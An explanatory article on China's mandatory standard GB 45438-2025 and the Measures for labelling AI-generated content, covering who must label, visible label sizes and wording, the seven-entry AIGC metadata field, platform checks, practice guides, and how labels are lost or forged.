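# China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025)

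## What the rules are and whom they bind

GB 45438-2025 is China's national standard for labelling AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. It specifies what a visible label must contain and where it goes, and how to write a second label, which users do not normally see, into a file's data. The Standardization Administration of China published the standard as *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a companion document, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content ("the Measures"), which determ ​ine who has to label and when. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation of the Measures, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

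Chinese officials presented the rules as a response to deception. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* (2025), from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes some of the incidents that preceded them. During the National Day holiday of 2024, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, head of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely.

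### How the two texts fit together

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads on the Measures and issued them jointly with the police ministry, the national broadcasting regulator and the industry ministry, which also oversees telecommunications. In a question-and-answer text translated by Geopolitechs, a CAC official said that the Measures assign responsibilities, while the standard supplies the practical methods. Article 11 of the Measures requires providers that label content to comply with mandatory national standards as well. A company whose notice has the wrong form therefore also breaches the Measures, even though they don't specify letter sizes or file formats.

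The prefix GB, short for *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks GB 45438-2025 as mandatory; standards that are only recommended carry the prefix GB/T. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* (2025) describes a mandatory standard's authority as close to that of law, and adds that compliance staff may find such a standard more useful in practice than the legal provisions. Of the six appendices to GB 45438-2025, only Appendix E, on the metadata format, is normative, or binding. The other five are informative, meaning that they explain or illustrate.

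Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credits the final text to the State Administration for Market Regulation and TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. But the standard's foreword lists the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the body that proposed and manages it. That office is the CAC under its Communist Party name, so the agency that leads on the Measures also manages the standard.

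TC260 also writes practice guides, which are not binding but show companies how to carry out the standard. The first, on the codes that identify providers in metadata, was approved on 14 March 2025, and more guides on particular file formats and uses are to follow, according to the official announcement on zgm.cn (2025). Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, calls the arrangement "1+1+N", meaning one normative document, one mandatory standard and any number of guides, in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026).

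### How the rules came about

Labelling duties in China are older than the Measures. Yu traces them to the 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which first required labels on synthetic content at the point where services distribute it. The CAC's 2022 deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*), in force since 10 January 2023, are the more important precursor. "Deep synthesis" covers the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 16 requires providers to label everything people generate or edit with their service, in a way that does not interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label for services that might confuse the public, and Article 18 forbids anyone to remove, alter or hide either label by technical means.

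The CAC and six other agencies then put the interim measures on generative AI into force on 15 August 2023, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The measures extended the labelling duty to generative AI services. Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions requires a conspicuous mark in a "reasonable" position but does not specify what a compliant label looks like.

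TC260 first proposed numerical requirements for labels on 8 August 2023, in a draft practice guide that was open for comment for only three days. The draft, summarised in Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), required a notice such as "AI-generated" to stay on screen wherever AI content appeared. The notice was to go in the corners, with text at least 20 pixels high or an area of at least 0.3% of the screen. The mandatory standard later replaced the pixel count with a proportion of the picture. The basic design survived, and Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) notes that the Measures' pairing of visible and metadata labels resembles the 2023 guide.

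On 14 September 2024 the CAC published drafts of both the Measures and the standard. Comments closed on 14 October for the Measures and on 13 November for the standard, according to Conventus Law (2024). SESEC, a European liaison project on Chinese standards, reported that European companies asked during the consultation how to label work made partly by humans and partly by AI. The final text does not answer this question, and its definition of AI-generated content has no threshold for mixed work.

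Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) found that "very little has changed from the original draft" in the final Measures, but some of the small changes matter to companies. The draft linked penalties to violations with severe consequences, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* (2024), while the final Article 13 covers any violation. App stores' task became easier. The draft would have required them to verify that an app offered the required labelling functions, but the final Article 7 requires them to ask the developer about generative AI and check the labelling paperwork.

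The standard is dated 28 February 2025. The four agencies signed the notice on the Measures on 7 March, and both texts became public on 14 March. Companies had until 1 September to comply. The CAC said they needed this transition of about six months to understand the rules and build the functions. Trivium China pointed out that China rarely releases a regulation and its matching standard together. This time, companies did not have to wait for technical detail as they had after the 2022 provisions.

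### Who has to label, and what counts as a label

Both texts define the same two kinds of label. An explicit label alerts the public with text, sound or graphics that users can plainly perceive, either in the content or in the interface around it. An implicit label is placed in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it, to record where the content came from. The required implicit label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data embedded in the file. The Measures also encourage, but do not require, providers to hide a digital watermark in the content itself.

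Under Article 2, the Measures apply to online information services that fall under the algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions or the generative AI measures, so a video site can be covered even if it generates nothing itself. The standard sorts providers of these services into two roles. A generation provider is any organisation or individual that offers the public a service for generating or synthesising content with AI, including through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). A platform, which the standard calls a "content dissemination service provider", distributes content online.

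Under the API clause, a company that sells access to a model and another that builds a public app on it can both fit the definition of a generation provider. Neither text divides the labelling duties between them, and a contract is the obvious way to do so.

The September 2024 draft expressly exempted organisations that developed or used the technology without offering it to the public in China, but the final Article 2 omits that exemption. The omission probably changes little, because the generative AI measures cover services to the public in China and the standard's definition of a generation provider also depends on serving the public. A company that uses a model only for internal memos would still seem to fall outside the rules. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*, written about the drafts, describes foreign providers that target the mainland public as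 likely to be covered. According to the CAC's question-and-answer text, separate Chinese rules that set their own labelling requirements for a particular activity take precedence. The text relies on a clause in the generative AI measures that gives news publishing, film production and the arts as examples.

The Measures distribute the duties as follows.

| Who | Duty | Article of the Measures |
|---|---|---|
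| Generation provider | Add an explicit label where the service falls under Article 17(1) of the deep synthesis provisions, including in files that users download, copy or export | 4 |
| Generation provider | Put an implicit label in the metadata of generated files | 5 |
| Generation provider | Supply content without an explicit label only at a user's request, after an agreement on the user's duties, and keep logs for at least six months | 9 |
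| Platform | Check metadata, show a notice beside confirmed, possible or suspected AI content, add its own details to the metadata, and give users a way to label | 6 |
| Generation provider and platform | Explain the labelling methods in the user agreement | 8 |
| Generation provider and platform | Include labelling materials in algorithm filings and safety assessments | 12 |
| App store | Ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials | 7 |
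| User | Declare AI-generated content when publishing it and use the platform's labelling function | 10 |
| Everyone | Do not maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal labels, or supply tools for doing so | 10 |

Generation providers and platforms share some rows because the Measures call both of them "service providers". Many large Chinese companies run both a chatbot and a social network, and have to perform both sets of duties. A Chinese law-journal article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations"), counts this overlap among the flaws of the Measures, along with inconsistent standards of performance and the lack of rules on remedies. The last complaint has some force, because the Measures contain no appeal procedure for, say, a photographer whose genuine picture a platform marks as "suspected" AI content.

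### Which services need an explicit label

Article 4 of the Measures does not contain its own list of services. It refers to the first paragraph of Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, which covers the following services where they may cause the public to confuse or misidentify something:

- chatbots, writing tools and other services that generate or edit text in imitation of a person;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that markedly change someone's vocal identity;
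- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and manipulated postures, in images or video;
- immersive, realistic virtual scenes;
- any other service that generates information content or significantly alters it.

Appendix B of the standard repeats this list under the same condition and updates it to name text-to-image services, music generators, and text-to-video and image-to-video services. The 2022 list would have covered these only through its final item. Appendix B is informative, so it cannot widen the legal duty, but it shows how the drafters understood that final item.

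Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes the duty as limited to content that could mislead or confuse the public, while Loeb & Loeb describe it as applying to AI-generated content in general. The CAC's question-and-answer text supports both readings, since one answer states the duty without any condition and another quotes the condition. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because Article 4 incorporates the first paragraph of Article 17, including its condition. But the condition gives little protection to a general-purpose image or video generator, because its users can make a realistic scene whenever they like.

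Services not covered by the first paragraph of Article 17 have a lighter duty under the second paragraph to offer a labelling function and tell users that it exists. At the draft stage, Conventus Law thought this group probably included non-human voices and images without faces. That reading now looks too lenient, because Appendix B lists image and music generation without limiting them to faces or human voices.

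The metadata duty in Article 5 applies even when the content is unlikely to confuse anyone. It builds on Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions, which covers everything people generate or edit with the service. The metadata must record the content's AI-generated status, the provider's name or code, and a content number. A company that runs a generator of abstract wallpaper patterns could argue that nobody mistakes the patterns for anything else and leave off the visible label, but it would still have to include the metadata.

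Under Article 9, a designer can ask a provider for an image without an explicit label. The provider can supply it once the user agreement sets out who must label the image and who is responsible for its use, and it must log the recipient. The exception covers only the explicit label, so the metadata stays in the file, and the designer must still declare the image as AI-generated and label it before publishing it.

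### Penalties and filings

Article 13 of the Measures leaves violations to the cyberspace, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, each acting under other laws and rules. It sets no fines itself because the CAC classes the Measures as a normative document, and China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties.

The two earlier sets of rules also cover enforcement. Article 22 of the deep synthesis provisions again refers to other laws, with heavier punishment for serious consequences, police penalties for public-order offences and prosecution for crimes. Under Article 21, regulators can make a service that poses a considerable information-security risk suspend updates, new registrations or other functions while it fixes the problem. Where no statute sets a penalty, the generative AI measures of 2023 let regulators issue a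 warning or public criticism and order a correction by a deadline. Regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

The law most often discussed is the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment raised fines and added an Article 20 on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) lists higher fines both for breaches of cybersecurity duties and for failure to remove illegal content. The maximum fine is now RMB 10 million, but that figure is a poor guide to the fine for a missing label. The amendment specified penalties for breaches of different duties without changing the duties themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), and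 Article 20 covers state support for AI and its oversight but creates no labelling offence. To use the new fines, a regulator would have to treat the missing label as part of a breach that the law does list, such as leaving prohibited content online.

For many providers, the first check on labelling comes during algorithm filing or a safety assessment, well before any question of a fine. Under the deep synthesis provisions, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a safety assessment when they launch new products or functions with such capabilities. Article 12 of the Measures requires labelling materials in both procedures. Conventus Law wrote in 2024, before the Measures were final, that labelling had already become a critical item in these reviews. A provider that completes the filing must display its filing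 number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public record, so outsiders can at least check whether a service has completed the filing.

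## How to make a visible or audible label

Clause 5 of the standard has separate rules for text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and the interface around them. These rules are mandatory. The Chinese text uses 应 ("shall"), though the Geopolitechs translation has "should" in almost every line, which can make the rules look like advice. Clause 5 uses 可 ("may") in only two places: a provider may repeat the label in the middle or at the end of a video, and may show it again while a virtual scene is running. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), the regulation on mandatory national standards, all technical requirements in such a standard must be compulsory and verifiable.

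The sample pictures in Appendices C and D are not binding. Appendix C, for example, shows image and video labels in the bottom right-hand corner, but they may be placed at any edge or corner. The notes under the clauses are not binding either. *企业产品标准编写指南* (2020), a Beijing guide to writing company standards that follows the same national drafting rules as GB 45438-2025, allows no requirements in notes.

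| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Speech at normal speed, or a set rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | None |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Lettering 5% of the shortest side; 2 seconds |
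| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Lettering 5% of the shortest side |
| Interface | Words that stay on display | Near the content, or at the top, bottom, background or another suitable place | None |

### The two-part wording rule

A written or spoken label must contain 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", together with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. The shortest labels allowed are therefore AI生成 and AI合成. The examples in the appendices use AI生成 and 人工智能生成合成.

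| Sample label | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI生成 | "AI-generated" | Passes wherever the standard calls for words |
| AI | | Passes as a corner mark in text; fails on an image, a video or an interface |
| AI辅助 | "AI-assisted" | Fails as a notice in words, because it has neither 生成 nor 合成 |
| AI辅助生成 | "generated with AI assistance" | Passes |
| 大模型生成 | "generated by a large model" | Fails, because it does not name AI |
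| AI-generated | | Probably fails if it appears only in English |

The standard puts the Chinese characters 生成 and 合成 in quotation marks as the words a label must contain, and the only Latin letters it accepts are "AI". Foreign companies that read the standard in English translation may miss this requirement. They can avoid the problem by using a bilingual label.

A label can include other words as long as it contains the two required elements. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a traveller who noticed a new line in a chatbot: "This AI-generated response serves for reference only." If the Chinese original uses 生成, that sentence would meet the wording requirement for an interface label. It would also have to stay on screen, so a pop-up that disappears after the first answer would not comply.

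### Text

A provider can label text with a notice in words or with a 角标, literally a "corner mark", which Geopolitechs translates as "superscript". The mark must contain "AI", but nothing else is required. Read literally, the clause would allow AI辅助 ("AI-assisted"), though a provider has little reason to rely on that reading when AI生成 ("AI-generated") is just as short.

One label is enough for a text of any length. A provider could comply by putting AI生成 after the last line of a fifty-page report, although someone who reads only the first few pages wouldn't see it.

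In the Chinese text of the Measures, Article 4 accepts either words or a "common symbol" as a text label. The standard narrows the symbol to a corner mark with the letters "AI". A sparkle or robot icon might therefore satisfy Article 4 but would fail the standard, and Article 11 requires providers to meet both.

### Images

The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. For a 1920 by 1080 pixel picture, in either orientation, the minimum is 0.05 × 1080 = 54 pixels. For a square picture with 1024-pixel sides, it is 51.2 pixels, which rounds up to 52. If a picture is not rectangular, the 5% applies to the shortest side of the rectangle that encloses it, according to a note in the standard, so the minimum for a round profile picture 400 pixels across is 20 pixels.

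These labels are large. The 2023 draft guide's fixed 20 pixels would be less than 2% of the height of a 1080-pixel frame. Chinese characters are roughly square, so at 54 pixels the eight characters of 人工智能生成合成 are about 430 pixels wide, or 40% of the width of a vertical 1080-pixel picture. AI生成 takes up about 15%. Designers who want to cover as little of the picture as possible will choose the short form.

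A label sized as a percentage of the picture stays in proportion when somebody shrinks the whole picture. Cropping is a bigger problem because the label has to sit at an edge or corner, where it is easiest to crop out.

The standard doesn't define how to measure the height of lettering. A font set to 54 pixels usually produces capital letters shorter than 54 pixels, so the "AI" in AI生成 could fall below the minimum even if the Chinese characters come close to it. The cautious method is to measure the visible letters. Under the regulation on mandatory standards, the national standardisation authority can issue an interpretation with the same force as the standard, and the department that organised the drafting handles questions about particular cases.

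The standard also leaves a gap on colour. The clauses on text and interfaces require a clear font and a clear colour, while those on images, video and virtual scenes mention only the font. Pale grey lettering on a white sky could still break the rules, because Article 4 of the Measures requires a conspicuous label on an image, and users have to be able to perceive any explicit label clearly.

### Video and virtual scenes

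The 5% rule also applies to video, so a 1920 by 1080 video needs lettering 54 pixels high. The label must appear in the opening picture and last at least two seconds at normal playback speed, which is 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The video still complies if a viewer plays it at double speed and sees the label for only one second. A clip shorter than two seconds cannot meet the minimum even with a label on every frame, and the clause contains no exception for such clips.

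Viewers who skip the opening of a long video miss a two-second label there, and anyone who trims those two seconds before reposting the video removes it. Further labels in the middle and at the end would help, but the standard makes them optional.

For video, the Measures seem to require more than the standard does. Article 4 calls for a conspicuous label in the opening picture "and" (和) at a suitable place around the player, while clause 5.4 of the standard mentions only the label in the picture. For text and audio, Article 4 joins labels in the content and labels in the interface with "or" (或者). The change of word suggests that a video needs both labels, although 和 could also be read as joining two places to choose from. English readers can easily miss the difference because the translation on AGORA is garbled at this point. A company that runs its own video generator should also put a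 line of text beside the player, which is easy to add and satisfies either reading. This text is separate from the notices that platforms have to add around users' posts.

Neither text explains how to label a video that combines real footage with a synthetic voice, such as a cloned one. A written label on the opening frame meets the video rule, but it is unclear whether the soundtrack needs its own label.

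For a virtual scene, the provider puts a label of the same relative size at the edge or corner of the opening view. The standard sets no minimum duration for this label and does not require it to reappear later in the scene.

### Audio

A spoken label must contain the same two elements as a written one and be spoken at normal speed. Normal Chinese speech is about 120 to 160 characters a minute, according to a note in the standard, so the six characters of 人工智能生成 take 2.25 to 3 seconds. Because the range appears in a note, a slightly faster label is not automatically a breach, but a one-second label would be hard to defend.

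The alternative is a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The Chinese text has a space between the two pairs that the Geopolitechs translation leaves out. Without a pause there, the rhythm is Morse code for the letter L. The standard requires only that the rhythm be clear and distinguishable, and doesn't fix the length, pitch or loudness of the sounds. With conventional Morse spacing and a short sound of a tenth of a second, the whole signal lasts 1.1 seconds, about half as long as the quickest six-character announcement.

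In the Q&A published with the Measures, the CAC presents the rhythm as one of several low-cost methods for companies. It also works in any language. But a listener who has never heard of the rule will probably take it for a notification sound, so a company can satisfy the standard without that listener learning that the audio is AI-generated. A spoken label is better wherever a few extra seconds of audio don't matter.

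For voice assistants, automated customer service and spoken navigation, a note in the standard defines the start and end of the audio as the start and end of one round of interaction. This implies that a provider relying on sound alone must include a label in every round. A direction to turn left lasts about as long as a six-character spoken label, so labels would make up about half of what the driver hears. The Measures let the provider put a written notice in the interface instead, which works for a phone app or a car's display. A telephone hotline or a speaker without a screen can't show a notice, so it has to use a spoken label or the rhythmic sound the standard also allows.

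### Interface labels and exported files

Clause 5.6 describes how to make an interface label but does not list the media for which it can replace a label in the content. Article 4 of the Measures allows this replacement for text and audio. An image needs a label in the image itself, so a caption underneath is not enough. Appendix D's examples of notices beside content likewise show a text area and an audio player. Other examples show the notice at the bottom of the interface or in its background.

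The simplest way to label a chatbot's output is to show a permanent line under the conversation, such as 内容由AI生成 ("content generated by AI"), so that the replies don't each need a label.

However, the line is not included when content leaves the app, so Article 4 extends the explicit label to downloaded, copied and exported files. *China further regulates AI-generated content* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025) lists these files as a separate place for the label. If a chatbot has a button that saves an answer as a document, the document needs a notice or a corner mark in its text. A speech generator with a written notice beside its player must also add a spoken label or the rhythm to the audio file that users download. An image that already has a compliant label in its corner does not need a second one.

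The rule is harder to apply to copying, because the article mentions copy functions but requires the label in a "file", and text on a clipboard is not obviously a file. A copy button that adds AI生成 to the end of the passage would avoid this problem. The rule probably doesn't cover text that users select with the mouse, because they aren't using a copy function built by the provider.

### Output without an explicit label

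Under the Article 9 exception, a user who asks for content without the explicit label becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep logs that record the recipient for at least six months. The AGORA English translation refers only to "relevant logs" and omits the requirement to record the recipient, so a company relying on it could keep the wrong records.

The provider "may" supply unlabelled content, so it can also refuse. The CAC's question-and-answer text refers to users who actively request it, which seems to rule out making unlabelled downloads the default and mentioning this only deep in the terms of service. Neither document specifies whether one request can cover everything a user makes afterwards.

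The CAC justifies the exception by the needs of industry. It is useful in professional editing, for example when an advertising studio combines ten generated pictures into one poster. If each picture had a label in the corner, the designer would have to crop or paint out ten labels, even though Article 10 forbids malicious removal and doesn't define "malicious". Article 9 allows the studio to work with pictures that have no visible labels and put one label on the finished poster before publishing it. A sound editor who mixes a synthetic voice into a radio play has the same problem with spoken labels. The law-journal article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* also describes difficulties with labelling in professional fields and supports exceptions that make the rules less rigid.

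Article 9 lets anyone, not just professionals, request unlabelled output for any purpose, and the provider has no duty to check whether the user later adds the label. Someone who wants a realistic fake of a public figure can accept the user agreement as easily as a designer can, but is less likely to keep to it. The metadata label is little help to an ordinary viewer. The logs help investigators only after the damage is done, and only while the provider keeps them. If the fake first circulates seven months after the provider supplies it, the provider may already have lawfully deleted the record of who received it. Providers can reduce these risks by offering unlabelled output only to business accounts and keeping the logs for longer, but the Measures don't require either step.

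The exception may also matter for APIs. An app developer often wants unlabelled images from a model company so that the app can add its own style of label. If the developer counts as a "user", Article 9 lets the model company supply unlabelled images, with the duties written into the contract. The Measures don't define "user", so the model company cannot be certain that the exception covers this arrangement.

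## How the metadata label is written, checked and passed on

The metadata label is a short piece of structured text that the generation provider writes into a file and each platform then updates. Clause 6 of the standard lists the information the label must contain, and Appendix E sets its format. The format does not encrypt the text, so anyone with a free metadata reader can see it.

### The seven entries

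Appendix E requires an extra metadata field whose name contains "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field's value has seven entries and is written in JSON, a common format for writing data as pairs of names and values.

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | "1" for AI-generated content, "2" for possibly generated, "3" for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation provider |
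| ProduceID | The generation provider's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generation provider |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

Every value is a string, so Label holds "1" in quotation marks rather than the bare number. The security data are optional, but both reserved entries are part of the fixed format, so a provider that doesn't use the entries should keep them with an empty value.

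Appendix E sets no maximum length, but values must "mainly" (主要) use a set of 92 characters, which covers the Latin letters, the digits and common punctuation. The set excludes spaces and Chinese characters. "Mainly" leaves some room for a company name in Chinese, but a code is safer. A quotation mark is also allowed if a backslash precedes it, since a bare one would end the value early and could make the whole field unreadable to software. Geopolitechs' English translation omits the backslash, so developers should take this rule from the Chinese text.

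The format has no field for the date a file was generated. TC260's practice guide of August 2023 included one. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* lists the earlier format's fields as provider, time and content number. Unless a provider includes the date in its content numbers, an investigator now has to ask the provider when it generated a file.

### One image on two platforms

Suppose that an image generator has the code PICGEN (all the codes and numbers here are invented). A user asks it for a picture of a flooded street. The generator gives the picture the number P0001 and writes this value into the file:

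```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"PICGEN","ProduceID":"P0001",
"ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"PICGEN","PropagateID":"P0001",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

Clause 6 requires the label to include the platform's name and number, but no platform has handled the picture when the label is first written. Under a note in Appendix E, the generation provider fills both places with its own details at that stage.

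The user then posts the picture on a platform whose code is SITEA. The platform reads the field, shows a notice beside the picture and enters its own code and number. Somebody downloads the picture and posts it on SITEB, which does the same.

| Stage | ContentProducer | ProduceID | ContentPropagator | PropagateID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | PICGEN | P0001 | PICGEN | P0001 |
| Posted on SITEA | PICGEN | P0001 | SITEA | A7731 |
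| Reposted on SITEB | PICGEN | P0001 | SITEB | B2290 |

The last version contains no record of SITEA. Clause 6 allows a file to keep only one copy of the metadata label, and the label has room for only one platform. This was deliberate, according to the article by the CAC's Yu Yonghe that Geopolitechs translated. Yu accepts that recording the entire chain would make content traceable, but argues that it would also raise platforms' transmission, storage and processing costs. The rules therefore require only the final platform's details.

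An investigator who finds the picture on SITEB can ask PICGEN who requested it and SITEB who posted it, but has to trace the route in between from the platforms' own records. SITEB could log SITEA's code and number before overwriting them, which would let investigators work backwards one platform at a time, but the Measures don't require this.

A similar problem arises when content passes through several AI tools. If the user has another company's service turn the image of the flooded street into a video, the video's metadata label has room for only one generation provider. Neither clause 6 nor Appendix E specifies which company to name. The video company will presumably enter its own code, and the label would then no longer identify PICGEN.

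### How a platform chooses the value

Article 6 of the Measures, in AGORA's translation, requires platforms to check three kinds of evidence in a fixed order. The three possible outcomes match the three values of the Label field.

1. The platform checks the file's metadata. If a label there clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is, and the value is "1".
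2. If the platform finds no metadata label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice warns that it may be, and the value is "2".
3. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it can treat the content as suspected. The notice reflects this, and the value is "3".

If none of the three applies, the platform adds nothing. Otherwise it must write the value, its own name or code, and its own content number into the metadata. A platform that strips metadata from uploads to protect users' privacy therefore has to put this field back.

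The picture of the flooded street could receive any of the three values. When the first user uploads the original file, SITEA finds PICGEN's field and keeps the "1". A second user posts a screenshot of the picture and ticks the box for AI content. The screenshot is a new file without PICGEN's field, so SITEA writes "2". A third user posts the same screenshot without ticking the box, but SITEA's software detects the characters AI生成 ("AI-generated") in the corner of the picture, so SITEA writes "3".

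The values indicate how strong the platform's evidence is, not how much of the picture AI made. If a user truthfully declares that a picture is AI-generated, the notice still says only that it "may" be, even though the user is best placed to know. An undeclared picture is classed only as suspected, even if it has a legible AI label in its corner.

The procedure also leaves two cases unresolved. The first is a screenshot. The platform labelling it usually doesn't know which service generated the picture, and Appendix E doesn't say how to fill in ContentProducer and ProduceID without that information. Empty values would at least keep the format intact. The second is a file that an earlier platform has marked "2". The first step doesn't fit because the label doesn't clearly identify the content as AI-generated, and the second step doesn't fit because the file already has a metadata label. The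 natural solution is to keep the "2" and show the matching notice.

Sources disagree about whether platforms have to look for traces. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of the first ten months of the rules, describes detection as a duty, but Yu writes that the system does not require it. Yu's account fits the wording better, because the third step begins only once a platform has detected something, while platforms must always check the metadata.

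Some platforms will buy these checks from another company. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes an image service and a video service that each estimate whether AI generated the content and return any AIGC metadata they find, so a single request covers the first and third steps. The text and voice services only make the estimate, so a platform using them has to read the metadata itself. The platform also has to collect the user's declaration on its own upload page. TC260 recognised Alibaba Cloud's system as a practice case for the standard.

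### The practice guides

TC260's practice guides specify where in a file the AIGC field goes, which Appendix E does not. Platforms need to know this to check for a label, because JPEG pictures and MP4 videos store metadata in different ways.

The March 2025 coding rules apply to both generation providers and platforms, according to the entry *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025) in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. They therefore cover the codes in both the ContentProducer and ContentPropagator fields.

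Six more guides followed on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect. TC260 had opened the drafts for comment on 24 June, so companies willing to build on a draft had about two months to prepare. According to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025), four of the guides cover metadata, one each for text, images, audio and video. The fifth covers the security of the label, and the sixth covers the detection of AI content.

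The image guide covers HEIF/HEIC, JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Its main method uses XMP, a widely used standard for storing metadata in many file formats. The metadata's location within the file varies by format.

| Image format | Where the field goes |
|---|---|
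| JPEG | XMP data in the APP1 segment |
| PNG | XMP data in an iTXt chunk |
| TIFF | A tag in IFD0, the first directory of the file |
| GIF | An XMP packet in an Application Extension block |
| WebP, HEIF/HEIC | Equivalent fields |

The guide also describes alternatives, such as PNG's simpler tEXt chunks and the UserComment entry in EXIF, the block where cameras store their settings. A platform that searches only the XMP data could therefore miss a label that follows the guide.

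For video, the guide covers MP4, MOV, AVI, MKV, WebM and FLV, and uses XMP for other formats. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025) notes that the guide's appendices give examples with ffmpeg and exiftool. Both programs are free, so a small developer can write the label without buying software.

Commercial services may need the field in a slightly different form. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* has customers supply the seven entries after the prefix "AIGC=" and convert the text to Base64, an encoding that uses only plain characters. Without the prefix, the service can't add the metadata.

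The June 2025 draft of the text guide covered PDF, Markdown, Microsoft's OOXML formats (such as .docx) and the Chinese document formats UOF and OFD, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text* (2025). Metadata suits text less than any other medium. Article 5 requires the metadata label in files, which don't include a chatbot's reply on the screen. If a user copies a paragraph from a labelled document into a post, the metadata isn't copied with it.

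### How labels get lost

A metadata label can be lost without anyone trying to remove it. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* lists screenshots, format conversion, export from editing software and reposting on another platform as possible causes. The table of image formats helps explain the risk of conversion. A program that turns a PNG into a JPEG has to find the field in one structure and rebuild it in another, and a program not written to do this leaves the field out.

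People can also remove the metadata label on purpose, although the Measures forbid malicious removal. Technical experts told Xinhua, the state news agency, that people now evade labelling by cleaning metadata, repeatedly changing a file's format and reposting it across platforms. In Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre, adds that platforms differ in their standards and in their ability to detect AI content. A file that one platform would label can therefore go unlabelled on another after a simple change of format.

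Under Article 6, a lost label also weakens the notice that viewers see. Content that should have had a "1" gets a "2" if the new uploader declares that it is AI-generated, or a "3" if the uploader doesn't but the platform detects signs of AI generation. Otherwise it gets no notice.

### Forged labels and the 40-digit example

The label can also be forged, because the AIGC field is ordinary text that exiftool can write into any photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture of a flood could add a field with the value "1" and PICGEN's code. A platform that followed the first step of Article 6 literally would then use the most definite of the three notices to tell viewers that the picture was AI-generated.

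The two reserved entries exist to prevent this, but their use is optional. Appendix F of the standard gives a weak example of a value for ReservedCode1. In it, a provider uses a hash algorithm to "digitally sign" the metadata, and the result is 40 hexadecimal digits. A hash algorithm turns data of any length into a short code that changes if the data change. It uses no secret key, so anyone can calculate the code. A forger who replaces PICGEN's code with a competitor's can store a new hash calculated from the altered metadata, and the check will still succeed.

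A real digital signature is made with a private key that only the signer has, and others check it with a public key. Appendix F may have been written with a keyed method in mind, but it doesn't name one. Since the appendix is only informative, providers can use a stronger method.

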